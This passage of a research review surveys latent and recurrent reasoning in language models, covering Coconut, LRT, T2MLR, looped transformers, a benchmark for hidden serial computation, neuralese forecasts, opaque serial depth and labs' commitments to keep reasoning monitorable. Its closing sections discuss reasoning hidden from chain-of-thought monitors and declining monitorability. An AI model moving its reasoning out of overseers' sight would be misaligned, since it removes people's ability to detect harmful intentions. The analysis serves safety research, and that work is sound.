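|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Direct answer | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Same stages, filler tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |

Coconut did worse than written reasoning on math, though with a third as many tokens, and much better on ProsQA. Hao and colleagues argued that a continuous thought can hold several possible next steps at once, so the model can explore them before settling on a path.

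The results with filler tokens cast doubt on that explanation. These tokens are the same for every question and carry no hidden state forward as input, yet the model did almost as well with them on ProsQA. Feedback made a large difference only on math, where the gap was ten points. The gain over a direct answer was also smaller in bigger models, falling from 5.7 points for a Llama model with 3 billion weights to 1.4 points for one with 8 billion.

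### What the thoughts contribute

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison and then removed the thoughts from the trained models. Coconut's score fell only from 98.0% to 97.8% on ProsQA, but from 35.7% to 7.7% on GSM8k. The signs of parallel search also appeared in the model with filler tokens. The staged training therefore seems to explain most of the ProsQA result, while the math model depended on its thoughts.

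A model may depend on its thoughts even when they aren't the best way to solve the problem. Aswal and colleagues also trained a version that sometimes saw examples from other training stages, and it scored 30.8% on GSM8k with its thoughts and 39.1% without them. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) also found that Coconut broke down when it had fewer thoughts than in training, and that mixing in earlier stages helped. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) found that changing the thoughts had little effect on the model's answers, and that the thoughts tended to pick up shortcuts in the data.

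Coconut has also done poorly on newer models. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (Amos, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original code, run on Qwen2.5 models, scored 32.7% on school math, compared with 34.1% for answering directly and 60.5% for written reasoning. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) reports 76.1% on GSM8K for Coconut with Qwen3-8B, and 89.2% for its own method, Switch, which alternates between text and hidden thoughts and adds reinforcement learning. But Switch used about 1,600 tokens per problem and Coconut about ten, so the text may account for much of the gain.

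Amos and colleagues avoided the sequential passes by giving the recurrence a known target. Their model writes short notes as it reads a question, compresses each note into vectors and adds them to the next few tokens. The training data contain the correct notes, so the model can train on all parts of the question in parallel, as it can on ordinary text with teacher forcing. The model scored 42.2% on school math. After training on sequences of up to 40 coin flips, it tracked sequences of up to 100 without an error, while a model that wrote out its reasoning got 64% right. A person or another model must mark where each reasoning step belongs, which would be hard to do for trillions of tokens of ordinary text.

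### Approximate feedback in pretraining

In 2026 several groups tried to pretrain with feedback by estimating the hidden states in parallel. Like the Newton solvers for nonlinear RNNs, their methods guess every state and then refine the guesses. But they refine them by running the network again with the latest states as input, so they don't need the enormous Jacobian matrices that Newton's method uses.

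Huang and colleagues' Latent Recurrent Transformer (LRT) passes a state from one of its upper-middle layers to the layers at the next token. In a 20-layer model, the state after layer 12 worked best. Training on a text takes three stages:

1. The model processes all positions together without feedback and stores their states.
2. It processes every other position again, using the stored states of the positions just before them.
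3. It processes the remaining positions again, using the states from stage 2.

The number of stages stays at three however long the text is. The method takes about twice the arithmetic of ordinary training, because the model processes each position twice.

Huang and colleagues compared the approximation with exact feedback by training small eight-layer models on texts of 256 tokens. They measured bits per byte, the loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes. The ordinary transformer reached 1.082, exact feedback with 256 stages reached 1.066, and the three-stage method reached 1.070, keeping 75% of the gain from exact feedback.

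At 2.1 billion weights, LRT reached 0.695 bits per byte, while a transformer with about the same training arithmetic reached 0.699. LRT took 9% longer to generate each token and trained at only 36% of the transformer's speed, although the arithmetic suggests 50%. In the same training time, the transformer could train on about 2.8 times as much text, and interpolating between the paper's results suggests it would then also reach about 0.695. With current software, LRT therefore does better when both models train on the same amount of text, but not when they train for the same amount of time.

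LRT also partly addresses the problem of outdated states in reinforcement learning. The model saves its hidden states while it writes a rollout, and the update uses them as the first guess. After reinforcement learning on GSM8K, the transformer solved 7% of problems on the first try, LRT solved 12%, and LRT with the saved states solved 14%. These are low scores from small models, but they suggest that an update doesn't have to reprocess every rollout token by token.

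### Feedback through the middle layers

In *T2MLR*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) restricted feedback to the middle of the network, where they expected most abstract reasoning to happen. Their design mixes the state after a later middle layer into an earlier middle layer at the next token, and a gate controls how much gets through. Training refines the states 16 times, but each round runs only the middle layers.

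They pretrained 30-layer models with 135 million weights on 10 billion tokens. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 42.8% for an ordinary transformer, 43.4% with feedback across all the layers and 44.1% with feedback across layers 13 to 18. On a harder version of the five-cup problem, where the model also had to look up a code for each arrangement, a four-layer model with feedback was nearly perfect on lists as long as those in training. An LSTM and a transformer of similar size failed.

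The largest experiment added feedback to SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, an already trained transformer with 1.7 billion weights, during a short round of fine-tuning on math. The model then scored 39.9% on GSM8K and 18.0% on the harder MATH500, compared with 35.8% and 12.8% for the same model fine-tuned without feedback. A developer could try feedback without repeating pretraining, and generation would take at most about 8% longer.

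But training with feedback takes two to four times as long. When Cai and colleagues trained the 135-million-weight transformer without feedback for as long as the best version with it, the transformer's average rose to 45.3%, compared with 44.1% for the feedback version. Feedback produced larger gains on some reasoning tasks, but they compared the models at equal training time only on the general benchmarks.

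Both designs also train on much shorter chains than they use in generation. In LRT's three stages, feedback can cross only two token boundaries, and in T2MLR each refinement extends it by one token. During generation, the chain continues until the text ends. Attention can connect distant tokens in both cases, but neither model gets much direct training in carrying a hidden calculation across thousands of tokens.

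Cai and colleagues found that parallel refinement matched exact feedback to within 0.005 in loss, in models with up to a billion weights. This supports using parallel refinement to approximate the forward pass. But both versions limited the backward pass to the last four steps of feedback, because full backpropagation took too much computation. The experiment therefore can't show what a model would learn if the training signal crossed the whole text.

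### An extra thought between words

LRT normally makes one pass per token. *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (Huang, He and colleagues, Microsoft and University of Wisconsin–Madison, September 2026) adds a second pass by inserting a thought token after every ordinary one. The thought token takes the hidden state from the first pass as its input and goes through the same layers. Its final state predicts the next word and then feeds into that word's computation.

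The team compared this design with an LRT that had twice as many layers, so both ran the same number of layers per word. The models were mixtures of experts with 16 or 20 layers, based on ordinary transformers with 0.8 and 1.3 billion weights. The table gives bits per byte.

| Model | 16 layers | 20 layers |
|---|---|---|
| LRT | 0.798 | 0.762 |
| LRT with one thought token | 0.783 | 0.742 |
| LRT with twice as many layers | 0.780 | 0.741 |

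At the smaller size, the thought token lowered the score by 0.015 and doubling the layers lowered it by 0.018, so the thought token recovered 83% of the gain. At the larger size it recovered 95%, for an average of 89%. The model with the thought token had about 48% fewer weights than the deeper model. Part of the recovery came from varying the number of thoughts in training, since a 16-layer model that always used one thought recovered only 67%.

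Feedback between words also helped. Keeping the thought tokens but cutting the link from each thought to the next word worsened the 16-layer model's score from 0.783 to 0.792.

An ordinary transformer with twice as many layers still did slightly better than the thought-token model for the same amount of training computation. Its lead shrank from 0.014 to 0.001 as the budget grew, and the thought-token model used only half as much text. This could make feedback attractive when good training text or memory is scarce. But the deeper LRT's lead over the thought-token model grew from 0.003 to 0.006 with more data, so separate layers seem to become more valuable in longer runs. The models also got worse when they used more thoughts than they had in training.

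### Keeping the exact chain

*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026) proposes keeping exact feedback but running only part of the network one token at a time. In this design, 48 encoder layers process a known text in parallel, and 48 decoder layers process its tokens in order. The decoder passes its final hidden state and a short cache of recent keys and values from each token to the next. After 1,000 tokens, the longest path of computation has gone through 48,000 decoder layers.

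Training backpropagates through the whole chain, which avoids the short-chain problem of LRT and T2MLR, but each token must again wait for the one before it. If the decoder accounts for half of a 10-millisecond pass, the forward passes of the 15-trillion-token run would still take about 1.2 years. For reinforcement learning, Zhang proposes rerunning each complete rollout with the current weights, which keeps the calculation exact but also sequential. Zhang presents the method as a design and writes that its gains in reasoning and hardware efficiency "remain to be established".

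### A path through the cache

A looped transformer can gain token-to-token feedback as a side effect of saving memory. Normally each pass reads only the keys and values that earlier tokens stored during the same pass. Huginn can instead reuse a limited number of cache slots. With ten passes and five slots, the sixth pass overwrites what the first pass stored, so the next token's first pass reads keys and values from earlier tokens' sixth pass.

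When the model generates the next token, that token's first pass reads keys and values from the previous token's sixth pass. The new token's later passes can build on that result, and the following token can use their output in the same way. Each token still takes only ten passes, but the chain grows by about five passes per token, or about 5,000 over 1,000 tokens. Cai and colleagues point out that Ouro can also use keys and values from later passes in earlier ones.

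Cache sharing doesn't always create this path. In GLM-5.4, the second pass reads keys and values from the first, so information never moves back to an earlier pass.

The path also disappears when a model processes known text in parallel, because all tokens make their first pass together, before any has reached the sixth. A model trained this way would get no direct signal for using the path, though reinforcement learning could still reward rollouts in which the path happened to help.

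### LatentMathBench

LatentMathBench tests OpenAI's models for signs of such hidden serial computation. It gives a model a long chain of assignments, such as a = 5, b = 2, b = a + b, a = b − 3, and asks for a variable's final value. The model has to answer with just a number, and LatentMathBench checked that it had used no reasoning tokens. A model's horizon is the number of steps at which it gets half the answers right.

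GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about four times that of the next best OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and seven times GPT-4's. The author later found that Astra could sometimes predict the result of a long chain by statistical shortcuts, without working through every step, because multiplication and division make some results much more likely than others. The author then added two versions that make such guessing harder, one using only swaps and the other using addition, subtraction and a bitwise operation. All the models scored lower on these versions, but Astra still led by a factor of about three.

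This is good evidence that Astra is unusually capable without written reasoning, but it doesn't establish how the model is built. A modest increase in depth could explain the result. The swap version resembles the five-cup problem, where Merrill and Sabharwal's construction would need only six or seven extra layers to handle a sequence three times as long. Pachocki's statement that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's would allow many more extra layers than that, with or without a loop. Better training could also teach a model to use its existing layers more effectively.

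The format of the test makes feedback through the cache less likely to explain the result. The whole chain of assignments is in the prompt, which servers usually process in parallel, so there would be hardly any feedback before the answer. Feedback could still explain the result if OpenAI processes prompts token by token or refines them over several passes, but the company hasn't published those details. A more direct test would have the model write meaningless filler before it answers, and measure whether its horizon on the swap problems keeps growing as the filler gets longer.

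## 2025 to 2026: Forecasts and disputes about full recurrence

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI in which a fictional leading company adopts token-to-token feedback, or neuralese, in March 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated that passing back the hidden vector could transmit over 1,000 times as much information as passing back a written token.

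Kokotajlo and colleagues also guessed why no leading company had used this kind of feedback yet. Feedback prevents parallel training, both in pretraining and in fine-tuning on known answers, so the GPUs do less work per second. Post-training could have used feedback with less loss of efficiency, but it was still a small part of the process and the gains were limited. They expected the trade-off to improve greatly by April 2027, because techniques would improve and post-training would make up a larger share of training.

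The premise about post-training has held. Reinforcement learning grew from a tiny share of compute in 2024 to a substantial one at several companies, though pretraining still dominates at many developers that do their own pretraining. The premise about techniques has only partly held. The parallel approximations of 2026 avoid token-by-token training, but in the fairest comparisons so far they don't beat an ordinary transformer trained for the same time.

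As of early December 2026, no leading company has said that it uses token-to-token feedback. The loop that OpenAI's Astra reportedly uses runs in depth rather than from token to token, so it wouldn't fulfil the forecast even if OpenAI confirmed it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its scenario's predictions for 2025 and put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, but it didn't grade neuralese.

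Kokotajlo doesn't seem to have thought this step in the scenario very likely in any given year. A comment in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* quotes him as giving "maybe like 8%/yr" to a breakthrough that would lead to superhuman coders within a year or two, and neuralese was only one of his examples.

*My AI Predictions for 2027* instead forecasts that language models will still reason in text. So far, this is true of every model near the frontier whose design is public. The paper also predicted broad agreement that language models were reaching a plateau, but that prediction looks wrong at the end of 2026, since models have kept improving while still reasoning in text.

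### Thirteen arguments

*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a 2025 post, collects six arguments for such a transition and seven against. It defines neuralese as reasoning in long opaque chains of recurrence and sets the threshold at 10,000 serial operations without readable text. A single pass through a large transformer takes about 500. By that count, GLM-5.4's 106 layers come to roughly 530 operations, about a twentieth of the threshold.

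*AI 2027* also makes two of the arguments in favour, that information is lost in each token and that post-training is growing. A third argument is that a model with hidden recurrence can do everything a model with written reasoning can, and can also reason in hidden states when that is more efficient. This is true of what such a model could represent, but training still has to find the better method. Coconut scored lower than written reasoning on school math even though its designers trained it with exact feedback.

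Training data provides one of the better arguments against full recurrence. Text from the internet and from other models contains reasoning steps in words, so pretraining teaches a model to reason in words without extra training. No comparable collection of hidden vectors exists. A recurrent model would have to develop its own representation later, and would still have to translate its results into essays, emails and code. Coconut's staged training was an attempt to work around the lack of target vectors.

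The post also argues that companies rarely let a training run last longer than six months, because they want to use the newest hardware and methods. A deeper chain makes each update slower, and beyond the critical batch size, larger batches can't make up for it. This is a serious problem for pretraining, since the forward passes of a 15-trillion-token run with exact feedback would take 2.4 years, as estimated in the previous section. The delay matters far less if only the last few thousand updates use the deeper chain.

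One argument against full recurrence has weakened. The post argued that neuralese would need a drastically different architecture because small changes to the transformer had failed. Since then, Cai and colleagues have added feedback to an already trained model with 1.7 billion weights and improved its math scores, and Zhipu has converted a flagship model into a looped one. Neither result shows that long hidden chains work at the frontier, but a developer might be able to build neuralese by modifying a transformer.

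The post ends without a confident prediction, though it leans slightly further towards transformers than the prediction markets it cites.

### Roger's question about text

In one of those markets, *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts*, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger asked about the first publicly announced AI that speeds up AI progress 30-fold. Laboratories using it would do in 10 days what would take 300 with only 2020-level AI.

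An AI "primarily uses text" if it takes at least a million serial operations to produce its answer and no chain of more than 100,000 of them bypasses words that at least some people can read. Only heavy operations such as matrix multiplications count. A pass through GPT-3 takes about 400, so a model of that depth could chain 250 passes in hidden states, without producing text, and still qualify.

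The definition therefore allows a looped transformer with a modest number of passes but excludes long token-to-token feedback. It excludes even a model that writes readable text if its hidden states carry a long enough calculation alongside the text.

Traders on Manifold's *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text?* put the chance at 47% in December 2025, but there were only ten of them. In *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications*, Roger estimates the chance of a narrower claim. Assuming human-level general AI arrives before 2030, he gives about a 20% chance that three hypotheses are all true. These are that the first such AIs will have language models at their core, that a single pass won't be enough to plan humanity's defeat, and that the models will solve complex tasks in English text.

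Models now write chains of thought far longer than a million operations, so the condition about long reasoning has held. The condition about hidden paths can't be settled until an AI has the required effect on research.

### The bet between Frankle and Rush

The AI researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush made a public bet on the broader question of whether transformers will keep their lead, with Frankle betting that they will. For him to win, "a Transformer-like model" must still "hold the state-of-the-art position in most benchmarked tasks" involving language on 1 January 2027, according to *Is attention all you need?*, a Manifold market that copies the wager.

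With less than four weeks left, Frankle looks likely to win. All 11 leading open models that Tan and colleagues compared in September keep some form of attention, though the developers of the best closed models don't publish their designs. The main uncertainty is what counts as "Transformer-like", since 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers are recurrent. A trader on a related market, Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, asked whether Mamba was a transformer. That market's rules avoid part of the problem by counting close calls in the transformer's favour.

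The market on the bet stood at 64% in April 2026. A similar question, opened in 2024 on the forecasting site Metaculus, stood at 98% in October 2025. One trader gave up a position against transformers because they expected researchers to abandon the search for new architectures for reinforcement learning. That prediction has held up poorly, since researchers in 2026 have both done more reinforcement learning and produced a series of new hybrid and looped models.

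The bet is also weak evidence about full recurrence, because Rush could have won with a linear recurrence that trains in parallel, even if the LSTM never returned.

### What the prediction markets measure

Two other Manifold markets forecast when a leading model will reason in hidden states, but their definitions differ a lot. *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?* requires a model whose hidden state can go through part of the network an arbitrary number of times without becoming a token, so a model fixed at two passes wouldn't qualify. The other market, on latent-space reasoning, counts any model that reuses the same weights on a hidden state before it writes the next token, including looped transformers.

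| Deadline | Arbitrary number of passes (December 2025) | Any reuse of weights (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 38% | 39% |
| 1 January 2028 | 54% | 57% |
| 1 January 2029 | 66% | 65% |

The second condition is much easier to meet, yet the forecasts are almost the same. These prices are weak evidence because one market has seven traders and the other has 16, and the traders may not have read the definitions closely. If Astra is looped and the second market's creator judges it the best reasoning model, that market could resolve "yes" without any feedback between tokens.

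The forecast on Metaculus' *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025) moved later during 2025. In August, the median of 13 forecasts was 19 June 2027, with a quarter of the probability before 18 September 2026 and a quarter after 11 September 2028. By November, there were 49 forecasters and the estimate was 1 December 2027.

In February 2026, a longer-range Manifold market, *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"*, stood at 70% for the end of 2030. Its resolution depends mainly on whether people can follow the model's thinking, so recurrence isn't strictly necessary, and reasoning in a mixture of images, video and text could probably count too.

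### Opaque serial depth

Many researchers care about how much a model can compute between readable steps, but definitions based on loops or recurrence don't capture this. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposed measuring it by opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step.

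They first describe the network as a circuit of simple gates, such as ones that add or multiply two numbers or apply a function to one. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the results. The depth of a network is the number of steps in the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. The circuit must also be of reasonable size, since otherwise a gigantic table of answers would make any network look shallow.

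The next step is to mark which points in the computation people can read, usually the input and output tokens. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one readable point and the next. For an ordinary transformer, that is the depth of one pass, however long its written reasoning is.

Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on its depth. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text lengths, the bounds range from 4,490 steps for the version with 1 billion weights to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to the larger bound.

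They also worked out how the depth grows in other designs. In the table, $L$ is the number of layers, $T$ the number of tokens, $D$ the width and $N$ the number of hidden thoughts.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows as |
|---|---|
| Transformer | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| RNN layers | $(L + T)\log D$ |
| Continuous thoughts, as in Coconut | $L N(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Unreadable memory that persists between requests | No limit from $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

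The number of serial steps in an RNN grows with the number of tokens plus the number of layers, while with continuous thoughts it grows with the number of tokens times the number of layers. The same difference explains the gap between 1,023 and 24,000 serial steps in the 24-layer example at the start. If Gemma 3 27B could reason through 1,000 continuous thoughts, its bound would rise from 11,662 to about 11.7 million.

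The result depends heavily on what counts as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this takes judgement. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a more specific and fairly permissive rule so that companies could report comparable figures. A token counts as readable if the model learned to produce it by imitating text or other media that people can understand, and if developers haven't since turned it into a code for hidden states. Training must not send gradients back through it either. For a standard transformer, the resulting depth is roughly

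$$L \times (4\lceil\log_2 D\rceil + \lceil\log_2 T\rceil + 17)$$

With 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, this gives 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Running the whole stack twice would raise the total to 17,200. Redwood found no open reasoning model above 17,000 and would be surprised if a closed one had more than twice that.

Linear recurrences such as Mamba add only moderately to the figure, because Redwood's definition counts their shallower parallel form even when the model generates text one token at a time. Redwood still finds the extra depth of Kimi K3 somewhat concerning. It attributes DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high figure to a flaw in the definition, which gives full weight to long chains of very small operations.

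A company can calculate this number before training begins, which makes it useful for deciding what to build. But it doesn't measure whether a model's reasoning is clear, and it stays the same even if training turns the written reasoning into gibberish.

### Will laboratories hold back?

Companies have reasons beyond cost to keep reasoning in text. *13 Arguments* points out that developers and customers use it to see why a model misunderstood an instruction, and that companies use it to detect misuse and train later models. Safety researchers read it for signs of harmful intentions. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes a move away from English reasoning as one of the scenario's pivotal events.

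Some researchers at AI laboratories therefore argue for limits on architecture. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, write that developers "may want to avoid recurrent architectures" to keep models' reasoning understandable. This research recommendation doesn't bind the company. OpenAI has publicly committed to preserving its ability to monitor written reasoning, and reportedly limited Astra's looping for this purpose.

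Limiting depth hasn't been enough to preserve the ability to monitor models' written reasoning. Redwood notes that Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's earlier models, and thinks greater depth may be part of the reason. Pachocki called monitorability "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction", for reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture. OpenAI has also advertised a research job that includes preparing for the possible loss of monitorability.

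*13 Arguments* doubts that laboratories would keep readable reasoning for long if neuralese models turned out to be much more capable. The doubt is reasonable, since a company that holds back can't stop its rivals from switching. If companies disclosed their models' depth, as Redwood proposes, outsiders could at least see when a company departs from current practice.

Laboratories have so far lost little by holding back from token-to-token feedback. Published models that use it have shown small or mixed gains and trained more slowly, so a company that cared only about performance would have had little reason to put it in a flagship model. The laboratories' restraint would be seriously tested if feedback gave a large advantage at the same total cost. Looping may test that restraint sooner, because a developer may be able to deepen a looped model without pretraining a new one.
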